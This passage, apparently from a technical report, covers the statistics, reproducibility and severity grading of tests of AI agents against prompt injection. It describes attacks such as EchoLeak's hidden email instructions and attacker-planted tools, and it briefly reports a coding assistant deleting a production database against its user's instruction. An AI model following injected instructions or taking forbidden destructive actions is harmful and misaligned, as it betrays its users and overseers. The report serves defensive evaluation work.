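It takes much more data to show that one agent is more secure than another than to show that either has a low rate. The team has to choose how often it is willing to miss a real difference. A test with 80% power detects a difference of the stated size 80% of the time. For true rates p₁ and p₂ and the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

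n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. Telling 2% from 4% takes 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 per agent. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800, while 10% and 20% need only about 200. The design effect applies here as well. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,140 trials become about 9,300 runs in 930 scenarios. The test with 50 scenarios and 500 runs could reliably tell a 2% agent only from one with a rate of about 16% or more.

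Testing both agents on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers. Some scenarios are hard for any attacker and some are easy, and a paired comparison removes the variation that the two agents share. Suppose a team makes one attempt at each of 400 scenarios against both agents, and attacks succeed in 8 scenarios against agent A and 16 against agent B. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such data, ignores the scenarios in which both agents had the same result and compares the numbers in which only one was hijacked:

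χ² = (|b − a| − 1)² ÷ (b + a),

where a and b count the scenarios in which the attack succeeded only against A or only against B. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If all 8 successes against A were in scenarios where B also failed, then a = 0 and b = 8, and χ² is 6.1. If none were, then a = 8 and b = 16, and χ² is only 2.0. The two agents' rates are 2% and 4% either way, and their separate intervals overlap either way. A scorecard that prints one interval per agent therefore omits the information needed to decide whether they differ.

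If agent A fails in 2% of scenarios and agent B in 4%, about 385 shared scenarios are enough to tell them apart in the most favourable case, where B fails in every scenario that A does. If B fails in only half of the scenarios that A does, about 780 are needed. Sharing scenarios probably reduces the number needed by less in adaptive tests, where the agents face different attacks in the same scenario.

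Reruns are more useful in paired comparisons than for estimating a single rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing, results typically varied more between runs than between questions. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many runs lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data come from capability tests, so the gain may differ for attacks, but any team that keeps its results for each scenario can easily do the calculation.

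These sample sizes make many rankings doubtful. If two agents have true attack success rates of 2% and 4% and each faces 100 independent trials, the less secure one will tie with or beat the other about 27% of the time. The 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition form 78 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about four statistically significant differences even if all 13 were equally secure. The lowest and highest rates in the competition, 0.5% and 8.5%, are far enough apart that about 100 independent trials per model would usually separate them. Telling apart models with adjacent ranks may take thousands of trials per model, and a publisher without that much data should place them in the same group.

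### What guidance recommends and what publishers report

Official guidance now calls for reporting uncertainty with results, but little of it covers attacks on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft guide for evaluating language models and agents. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

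In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published similar advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running several trials per item, using a power analysis to choose the number of items, and reporting intervals or standard errors with the results. It excludes red-teaming and agent evaluations from its scope, but notes that many of its practices apply to agents.

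*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a method for tests with little data. The method fits one statistical model to all the results, with runs nested in items and items nested in domains. This moves the estimate for a domain with few results towards the overall average, so small samples are less likely to produce extreme scores. The Institute's *HiBayES* post describes a comparison of two AI models in which standard t-tests indicated a significant difference but the new method found no meaningful one. The method requires more assumptions and skill than a simple interval, and testers have to check that the statistical model fits the data.

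Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most evaluation reports gave no measure of uncertainty. Practice in agent security is now mixed. *TACT-Bench*, *APort Vault* and *MemForm* (2026) all report intervals that allow for clustering. *MemForm*, a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, does this by keeping related queries together when it resamples. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) gives intervals for paired differences. It also recalculates its results with failed runs dropped, then counted as successful attacks, then counted as unsuccessful ones, which matters because 229 of 3,240 runs on one model had failed. But Dziemian and colleagues summarise their competition with a range of success rates and no intervals.

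A publisher that gives an interval should also state the number of scenarios, the number of runs per scenario, and the level at which it accounted for clustering. Without these, a reader can't tell whether "0 of 500" means 500 scenarios run once each or 10 scenarios run 50 times each.

All these formulas treat the tested scenarios and attacks as random draws from a larger population. In practice, a team writes them or collects them from whoever took part, so the results apply, at best, to similar ones. If no attack succeeds in 2,995 independent trials with weak attacks, a team can claim a success rate below 0.1% for weak attacks, but it has no upper limit on the success rate of attacks unlike those it tested.

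## Repeating the test: same team, another team, later version

Confidence limits account only for chance differences in which scenarios and runs were sampled, but repeating a test can change much more. When the same team reruns it, the result can shift because of randomness in the model or hidden details of the software. Another team usually also uses its own harness, prompts and scoring code. By the time someone tests a later version, the developer may also have changed the model, the product or its safeguards.

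### The same team reruns the test

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an agent can resist an injection in one run and follow it in the next. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment the agent read the injected text, then let it continue several times from there. Two runs of the same task ended the same way 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning, but 65% to 94% of the time with reasoning, because the agents made part of the decision while they reasoned. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-8B needed 3 to 11 runs per task in three of AgentDojo's four environments for the majority result to be right 90% of the time.

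Even without this randomness, the result still depends on chance. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested seven agents built on open-weight models on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public benchmark. Each case gives the agent two legitimate tools and one planted by the attacker, with an injected instruction in the planted tool's description. The agents ran at temperature zero on a server that handled one request at a time. For all seven, two runs gave identical verdicts if they had the same hash seed, a number unrelated to the agent that Python picks at random when it starts. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts but moved its ASR by at most 5 points, because changes in the two directions largely cancelled.

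The cause was a single step in ASB's code that stores the tool names in a Python structure with no fixed order. The seed determines the order, and therefore whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the verdict never differed.

Fixing the hash seed makes results perfectly repeatable, but only for one arbitrary tool order. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another. ASB's own paper reports 39 effects of such prompt defences, each as a single value, and 32 are no larger than the 5 points that changing the seed alone could produce. Many of the 32 may still be real, because Bounite and Iklassov tested different models from those in ASB's paper. They propose shuffling each case's tools with a recorded random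 key and averaging over several keys. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed changed no verdicts, and in a test with eight new keys, the task-repeating defence lowered ASR by a statistically significant 4.8 points.

Testers of commercial agents rarely control the server. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs through public interfaces, 13.8% of verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent such variation. Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

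Model judges can also change their decisions when the same evidence appears in a different order. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven judges whether to allow each of 98 tool calls that agents had proposed, presenting the evidence for each call in 7 to 11 different orders. Six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals. The most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. When the order stayed the same, no judge changed its decision on more than four proposals. These judges were screening actions rather than scoring attacks, but a judge that scores a long log could easily have the same weakness.

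Monteuuis and colleagues report that an attack's success rate can fall by up to 30 points when it has to work more than once. They studied jailbreaks of chat models, not agents, and their detailed results show a fall of 12 to 24 points when an attack needed ten "harmful" verdicts in a row instead of one. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts and is not evidence that the attacks failed on a second try.

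Even with a perfect judge, requiring an attack to succeed repeatedly would be the wrong measure for most buyers, because an attacker usually needs only one success. An attack that works half the time has a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

### Stable averages and unstable findings

Gemma 3 27B had the same attack success rate, 8.2%, in two runs with different hash seeds, but 28 of its 400 verdicts differed. Of the 33 attacks that succeeded in the first run, 14 failed in the second, and 14 attacks that had failed earlier succeeded.

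A buyer who compares agents by their overall rates can mostly ignore this if the test has enough scenarios. It matters more to a buyer who is concerned about one dangerous use, such as approving payments, and checks whether the few attacks on that use succeeded. If those attacks all fail in a single run, that is only weak evidence that the agent is safe for that use.

Developers work from individual findings, so the instability affects them directly. If 14 attacks stop working after a patch, the patch may have done nothing, since 14 stopped working on Gemma without one. The developer can check by running each attack several times before and after the change. The patch probably blocked an attack that worked in 8 of 10 runs before it and in none of 10 afterwards, but a fall from 1 in 10 to none is very weak evidence. Repeated runs also find more weaknesses. Pairs of seeds disagreed on an average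 of 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's cases, but over five seeds the verdict changed at least once in 27% of cases.

Unstable findings are most troublesome when a single result can block or approve a release. In the Amazon study *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had model judges score the same recorded runs of two business analytics agents five times. The scores changed little on average, but only 82% of cases in one evaluation framework and 92% in another received the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such judges to find patterns of failure, but not to make automatic release decisions.

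### Another team repeats the test

A second team that noticed ASB's random tool order might sort the tools alphabetically, which would give Llama 3.1 8B an ASR of 48.2%. A third team that sorted them in reverse would get 29.5%. Alphabetical order puts the attacker's tool first because the names of the attacker's tools in ASB all begin with a capital letter, and the sorting code puts capitals before lower-case letters. The order also affects comparisons between models, since Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B are 0.4 points apart in one order and 12.6 in the other. The relevant figure is 48.2% if real attackers can choose where their tool appears in the list, but if the position is arbitrary, the average over random orders, 38.1%, is better.

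Results also vary with the wording of the prompts. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested how well three models called the right functions. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning typically caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning them unchanged.

The most thorough evidence on such choices comes from tests of skill at security tasks, not of resistance to attack. In a September 2026 audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found 15 recurring kinds of fault. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while reasoning, before answering, so its answers came out empty. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens (pieces of words), but the service that hosted GPT-5.4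 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3% because letters in the error messages sometimes matched the right answer. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%. A third benchmark left unreadable answers out of the score, so Gemma 4 scored 100% by giving two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with one standard set of choices, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. They acknowledge that some of their choices are debatable, so the new ranking isn't necessarily correct.

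Technical failures that make a model look unskilled in these benchmarks can make it look secure in an attack test. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's ASB runs, the model server rejected every request because of how the request was formatted. No attack reached a model, so ASB reported an ASR of 0%.

Faulty attack code has a similar effect. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for jailbreak research that includes corrected versions of 12 attacks. Correcting how the software converts text into tokens raised the ASR of GCG, the method that searches for text to add to a prompt, by up to 28% on some models, even though the model, harmful prompts and attack method stayed the same. The code that runs the model also matters. With randomness turned off, standard code for processing several prompts at once gave the same answers as processing them one at a time only 19% of the time for Llama 3.1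 8B, compared with 71% for the corrected code.

Written descriptions often leave out details that another team needs to repeat a test. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks and found too little documentation to reproduce 44 of the 72. One benchmark's paper specified random sampling, but its published script effectively turned sampling off, which changed one model's score by 40 points.

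Sharing the code avoids most of these disagreements but also passes on any bugs. A second team rerunning the benchmark Shaw audited would have got the same inflated ASR, because most of the attacks would again have failed to reach the agent. Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence if the second team rebuilt the test from its description instead of rerunning the original code. If their results disagree, the teams need each other's code and logs to find out why.

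### Testing a later version

A rating for one version may not apply to the next, even if the product keeps its name. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 changed between July and September partly because the tests began to include a fallback model. New permissions, a revised system prompt or a different filter could also change the results.

Some agents also change without a release, because they learn from their users. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) measured how ordinary user feedback affects resistance to indirect injection. The agents learned either through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, or by developing their skills. Average ASR rose for every model tested, by 3.0 to 39.3 points with reinforcement learning and by 14.0 to 48.8 points with skill development. On one messaging task, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B resisted every injection before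 reinforcement learning and followed 77.5% of them afterward. A rating made when such an agent was installed would be badly misleading.

The test can change too, for example when a provider updates the judge model. Suppose version 1.2 of the invented email assistant had an ASR of 6% in March, and version 1.3 has an ASR of 3% in September. The team retests version 1.2 in September and gets 4%. Leaving chance aside, the new version accounts for only one percentage point of the drop, and changes in the test or the server account for the other two. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the team can at least rescore the saved logs from that version with the current judge.

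### Open and secret attack sets

Another team can rerun the same attacks only if it has access to them. But once the attacks are public, developers can train on them, so the test set goes out of date sooner. That training still has some value, because criminals can read published attacks too.

Publishing a test can inflate scores, but doesn't always. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on new maths problems written to match a popular public set. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of a reasoning benchmark. Scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public half. Both studies measured skill, so neither shows how quickly developers adapt to published attacks.

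Secret test sets stay fresh longer, but outsiders can't check them. Shaw found the undelivered attacks by comparing the benchmark's code with its data. The benchmark had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have found the fault from its reports. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that testing a model through its developer's interface sends the developer every attack. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five ways test material can contaminate a score, and finds that a private test set addresses only one.

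Several arrangements try to get some of the benefits of both.

| Arrangement | Can developers train on the attacks? | Can outsiders check the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Open attacks in dated versions | Yes, after each release | Yes |
| Open harness, secret attacks | Only if the attacks leak | The code, but not the attacks |
| Public half and secret half | Yes, on the public half | The public half |
| Sealed attacks, released after the test | Not before the test | Yes, afterwards |
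| Secret attacks in a secure enclave | Not if the enclave works | Only what the parties release |

Dated versions are the simplest to run. If the publisher tests a few agents on both the old and the new set, readers can see how much of a change in ASR comes from the new attacks. But each public release soon ends up in developers' training data, so the publisher has to keep writing new attacks. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's partial release is closer to the second arrangement, with open software and mostly secret attacks.

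*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, has public and private parts. Its team won't run the private part on a model unless the operator promises not to keep the inputs or train on them. The team also reports the public and private scores separately so that readers can look for a gap.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam. Developers submit their models before seeing any tasks, and the organisers run them all in one harness. The organisers also publish a hash, a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks, so that any later change can be detected. Everything becomes public afterwards. Freezing the submissions also stops developers from testing many variants and publishing only the best. One developer reportedly tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models. The proposal has two weaknesses. Each set of tasks is unseen for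 only one exam, and developers who run their own models still receive the tasks during it.

A secure enclave could close that last gap. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, using secret prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Each side checks a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software, encrypts and uploads its secret material, and approves the code before it runs. But in the pilot, the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. The pilot also tested only a model's answers to prompts, and testing an agent would mean putting its tools and safeguards in the enclave too.

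An enclave protects secrecy but doesn't improve the attacks. A third party that holds a secret set could let an outside auditor inspect a random sample of attacks and logs under a confidentiality agreement. That would catch a fault as common as the one Shaw found, but probably not a rare one.

### What to record

A rerun needs more than the name of the model and the benchmark. The team should save:

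- **The system:** the model identifier, product version, system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards, reasoning setting and any fallback model. For an agent that learns, it also needs a snapshot of its memory and skills.
- **The attacks:** the version of the set and a hash of its contents. In an adaptive test, the record should include the attacker's budget and every attack it tried.
- **The software:** the exact version of the harness and its packages, random seeds, the order of tools, temperature, output limits, server settings and the date.
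- **The judge:** its code or model version, prompt, temperature, the number of verdicts needed for a success and the rule for failed runs.
- **The logs:** the full text sent to the model in each run, every tool call with its arguments and result, any action a safeguard blocked, the final reply and the verdict.

Logs should include the full text of each prompt because some chat templates insert the current date, as *AdversariaLLM* notes, so the same script can send a different prompt on another day. With complete logs, another team can correct a scoring error without running the agent again. The published rating should also include how many runs failed for technical reasons and how many verdicts changed when the same test was rerun.

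### When a rating expires

Tying expiry to events, with a calendar date as a backup, is better than using a date alone, because a product can change the day after a test or stay the same for a year.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, fallback, system prompt, tools, permissions or safeguards change | End the rating and retest |
| The agent learns from use | Retest after a set number of updates |
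| The attack set leaks or becomes public | Keep the rating for the tested version, but use new attacks for later ones |
| Someone finds a much stronger attack | Mark the rating as out of date and test with the new attack |
| Someone finds an error in the harness or judge | Withdraw the rating and rescore the logs if possible |
| The backstop date passes | End the rating unless a new test supports it |

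An agent that learns needs to be retested often. In one task in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, the attack success rate against an agent built on GPT-OSS-120B rose from 27.5% after 24 updates to 75.0% after 32. Testing every 50 updates might not have caught the jump until well after it happened.

Developers can change hosted products without telling anyone, so a publisher may also want a small, regular check. Suppose an agent's rating is 2%, and the publisher makes 100 independent attempts each month and ends the rating if six or more succeed. If the true rate is still 2%, about 1.5% of checks will end the rating by chance, which gives a 17% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the rate has risen to 10%, a single check has a 94% chance of detecting it. If it has only doubled to 4%, a check will miss the change about four times in five, so passing is not enough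 to renew the rating.

An expired rating should stay online with its date and the reason it expired, because some customers will still be running the version it describes.

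## Grading severity: whether the grades mean what they say

An attack success rate counts an attack that misfiles a newsletter the same as one that steals a password. Testers add severity grades to show which attacks are more serious, and developers and buyers often use the grades to decide what to fix first. Using them this way is sensible if different people would give a finding roughly the same grade, if higher grades go with more damage later, and if the findings stay in the same order of severity when the agent's permissions change.

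### Severity, likelihood and risk

A severity grade should express how much harm an attack does if it works. Likelihood is the chance that someone tries the attack and succeeds, and risk combines severity and likelihood. Suppose one attack on the invented email assistant would cost its owner $50,000 and has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, while another costs $1 and succeeds 100 times a year. The first is far more severe, but its expected loss is $50 a year, compared with $100 for the second. If a grade already reflects how easy an attack is, anyone who multiplies it by a success rate counts ease twice.

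FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity scale for software flaws. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS does not measure risk, but many people use it that way. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS and found that 56% used it in risk assessments and 59% used it to set priorities.

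### How CVSS works

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current version, an analyst first sets 11 Base metrics. Five describe the attack: where the attacker can launch it from, whether they must get around security features, whether it depends on special conditions, what access they need beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The other six rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack reaches. The 11 values form a text string called a vector, which a calculator turns into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

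The Base score assumes a reasonable worst case. Customers can adjust it with Threat metrics, such as whether working attack code is public, and Environmental metrics, such as their own safeguards. FIRST highly recommends this adjustment, but the NVD publishes only Base scores, and only 55% of participants in Wunder and colleagues' study used the optional scores at work.

Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, has a formula that readers can work by hand. A high loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) or availability (A) counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0. If the damage stays within the vulnerable system, then

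impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

An attack that steals a lot of data and does nothing else has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6. If the attacker can launch it over the internet with no special access, no defences to get around and no help from a user, the ease of the attack adds 3.9, for a score of 7.5. If the attacker has to touch the device to steal the same data, ease adds only 0.9, and the score after rounding up is 4.6.

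CVSS scores combine harm with ease of attack, so they don't measure severity alone. Users can also choose inputs to produce the score they want. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' study described arbitrarily choosing "physical" access to force a low score for a flaw that seemed minor.

### Where CVSS fits agents badly

CVSS suits ordinary software flaws in the programs around an agent. One example is a flaw in widely used software for connecting models to tools, listed in the public catalogue of known flaws as CVE-2025-6514. The flaw let attackers run their own code, and Help Net Security gives its score as 9.6. It was a mistake in specific code, and a patch could remove it.

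Prompt injection is harder to score, partly because its results vary between runs. FIRST says that the metric for attack complexity doesn't reflect how many attempts an attacker needs, so an injection that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in 500 tries. This would be fine if CVSS graded only severity, but it also counts other aspects of how easy an attack is. Analysts may also disagree about how to score an injection that depends on the model's random choice of words. It doesn't clearly fit "Low" complexity, which means that the attacker can expect repeatable success, or the separate metric for attacks that succeed only under certain conditions, such as a race between two processes.

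The harm also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. FIRST tells analysts to ignore specific configurations in the Base score and to assume the system has any configuration the attack needs. This is a reasonable simplification for a web server with a few common setups. But one company may let an agent read a calendar while another lets it pay invoices, so a score that assumes the worst case may apply to almost none of the customers.

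Finally, there may be no single flaw to patch. A developer can block one injected email, or one route for data to leave, but the model will remain open to other injections. Some harm involves no attacker. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. CVSS has no way to score that, although Help Net Security points out that an attacker could have used the same permissions.

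### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add what CVSS leaves out. According to the security company Spektion, it was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten properties of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). These are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. OWASP calls the total the factor sum and uses it to calculate an uplift:

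uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, assessors set the threat multiplier to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.00.

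In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is small. The assistant gets full marks for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, and half for autonomy, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 5.0, and adding it to the CVSS score gives 7.1, which is rated high. OWASP concludes that restricting the agent would reduce the risk more than patching the underlying flaw. This advice is sound and addresses a real gap in CVSS.

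The arithmetic is less convincing. If u stands for the factor sum divided by ten, times the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is

(1 − u) × CVSS + u × 10.

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and the maximum score. For a highly capable agent with a factor sum of 9 and the default multiplier, u is 0.873, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 gets an AIVSS score of 9.0, and one with a CVSS score of 9.0 gets 9.9. Both are rated critical, although the second would do far more damage. The scores in OWASP's examples are similarly compressed. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four bands, while the AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high.

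The uplift hardly changes the order of findings in these examples, although OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly. One pair changes places, and the shifted-goal attack stays last. The formula keeps two flaws in the order of their CVSS scores if they have the same factors, multiplier and safeguards. Any reshuffling therefore has to come from the assessor rating the factors differently for each flaw, which adds ten more judgments on which people can disagree.

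AIVSS does not settle the problem of varying results either. High unpredictability raises the score whether the attack works half the time or once in 500 tries. OWASP also calls the CVSS score a floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies that score too, so the final score can fall below it. With strong safeguards, OWASP's example of tool misuse would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4.

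OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they only show order. A step from 5 to 6 may not add the same amount of harm as a step from 9 to 10. But the AIVSS formula itself adds up ratings that only show order, and it counts "limited" tool access as half as bad as "full" access. OWASP describes its lowest mitigation factor as provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real use, which the other weights need too.

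### Do raters agree?

The agreement rate between two raters can look impressive when most findings get the same grade. Suppose two people each grade the same 100 findings as "high" or "lower".

| | Rater B: high | Rater B: lower |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: lower | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 findings. But each of them calls 80% of findings high, so if they graded at random in those proportions, they would both say "high" 64% of the time and both say "lower" 4% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond this 68%:

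kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

If each rater had called half the findings high, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. The table also shows that when one rater grades a finding "lower", the other agrees only half the time, so these grades are a poor basis for deciding what can wait. With only 100 findings, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62.

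*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports a similar case from outside security. The models that agreed best with human ratings of text matched them 79% of the time, but kappa between people and models was only 0.34 to 0.44.

For CVSS, the best evidence on agreement comes from a survey by Wunder and colleagues. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four of eight common types of flaw. The survey focused on three metrics that experts had said cause arguments. Participants agreed least on Scope, which records whether an attack affects systems beyond the vulnerable one. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to tossing ten coins. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined Scope, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes, and a measure of agreement beyond chance stayed below 0.1.

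Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them changed at least one severity band. Of the 118 repeat grades, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

These results probably overstate the disagreement on a typical flaw, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult metrics. The participants also worked alone, whereas an average of ten people take part in a CVSS assessment at their workplaces. But prompt injection raises the same difficulties as these metrics.

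### One Copilot flaw, several grades

CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send a user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak internal data. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, that customers had nothing to install, and that there was no evidence of real attacks.

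Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), according to the record history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 9.3 in its *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). But the primary score in the NVD record, as copied in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, is 7.5 (high). The two vectors differ only in that Microsoft's has the attack reaching other systems and causing a low loss of integrity.

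Under the version 3.1 formula, changing Scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the low integrity loss raises it to 9.3. Scope, the metric that Wunder and colleagues' participants found hardest to apply, therefore accounts for more than half of the gap.

Other scoring choices could have lowered the score. Microsoft and the NVD both recorded that the attack needed no user interaction. But for a malicious script stored on a website, FIRST's examples count the victim's visit to the page as user interaction, a rule that 42% of Wunder and colleagues' participants did not apply. If asking Copilot a question also counts, the NVD's score drops from 7.5 to 6.5, which is medium severity. Reasonable analysts could therefore place this flaw in any of three severity bands.

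Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a second grading method that uses a decision tree instead of a number, was no steadier. An assessment added to the flaw's record on 11 June 2025 gave its technical impact as "partial". Three days later, the entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as listed by GCVE (2025), gave it as "total".

Even a single database page can give two different grades for the same flaw. The security company STAR Labs covers two other Copilot information-disclosure flaws in *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). The CVSS vectors on the two pages are identical and give 7.5, but the impact values written out below them give 8.2 for the first flaw and 6.5 for the second, which puts the flaws in different severity bands. Microsoft's severity label, which is separate from CVSS, is "critical" for both.

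### Do grades predict exploitation or damage?

CVSS isn't designed to predict which flaws attackers will use, but anyone who patches in order of score is relying on it to do so. It can't help much if most flaws score highly. Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* reports that more than half of the 25,000-plus flaws disclosed in 2022 had high or critical Base scores. If a team fixes only the flaws in a grade that covers half the total, it can at most double the share of its fixes that go to flaws attackers use. Suppose attackers eventually used 1,000 of 25,000 flaws, all of them among the 12,500 rated high or critical. Attackers would have used 8% of the flaws the team fixed, compared with 4% if it had picked at random.

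The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. For the two Copilot flaws, STAR Labs lists probabilities of about 0.7% and 0.6%, close to the middle of the range for all flaws, and no known attacks. A severe flaw can be unlikely to be exploited, so the CVSS scores may still be right. But the low EPSS values show that a customer can infer little about the likelihood of an attack from a high CVSS score and a "critical" label.

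CISA and others also list flaws that attackers are known to have used. Testers can check grades against these lists, but the lists are less useful for agents. An attack on a hosted assistant happens on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't observe it, and many successful injections never get a CVE number. So if an agent flaw isn't on such a list, that is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

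Data on damage is scarcer still. The nearest test for AI compares experts' views with recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort 6,639 public incident records into 20 categories of risk, then compared the resulting ranking with a vote by about 29 practitioners on each category's importance. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Prompt injection came first in the vote but 12th by incidents, while misinformation came 13th in the vote but second by incidents.

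This doesn't show that the experts misjudged severity, because the incident ranking counts how often something was reported, not how much damage it did. A rare but disastrous attack should rank higher by severity than by frequency. Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low partly because companies defend against it. Most of their records also come from databases of software flaws, which list weaknesses whether or not they harmed anyone.

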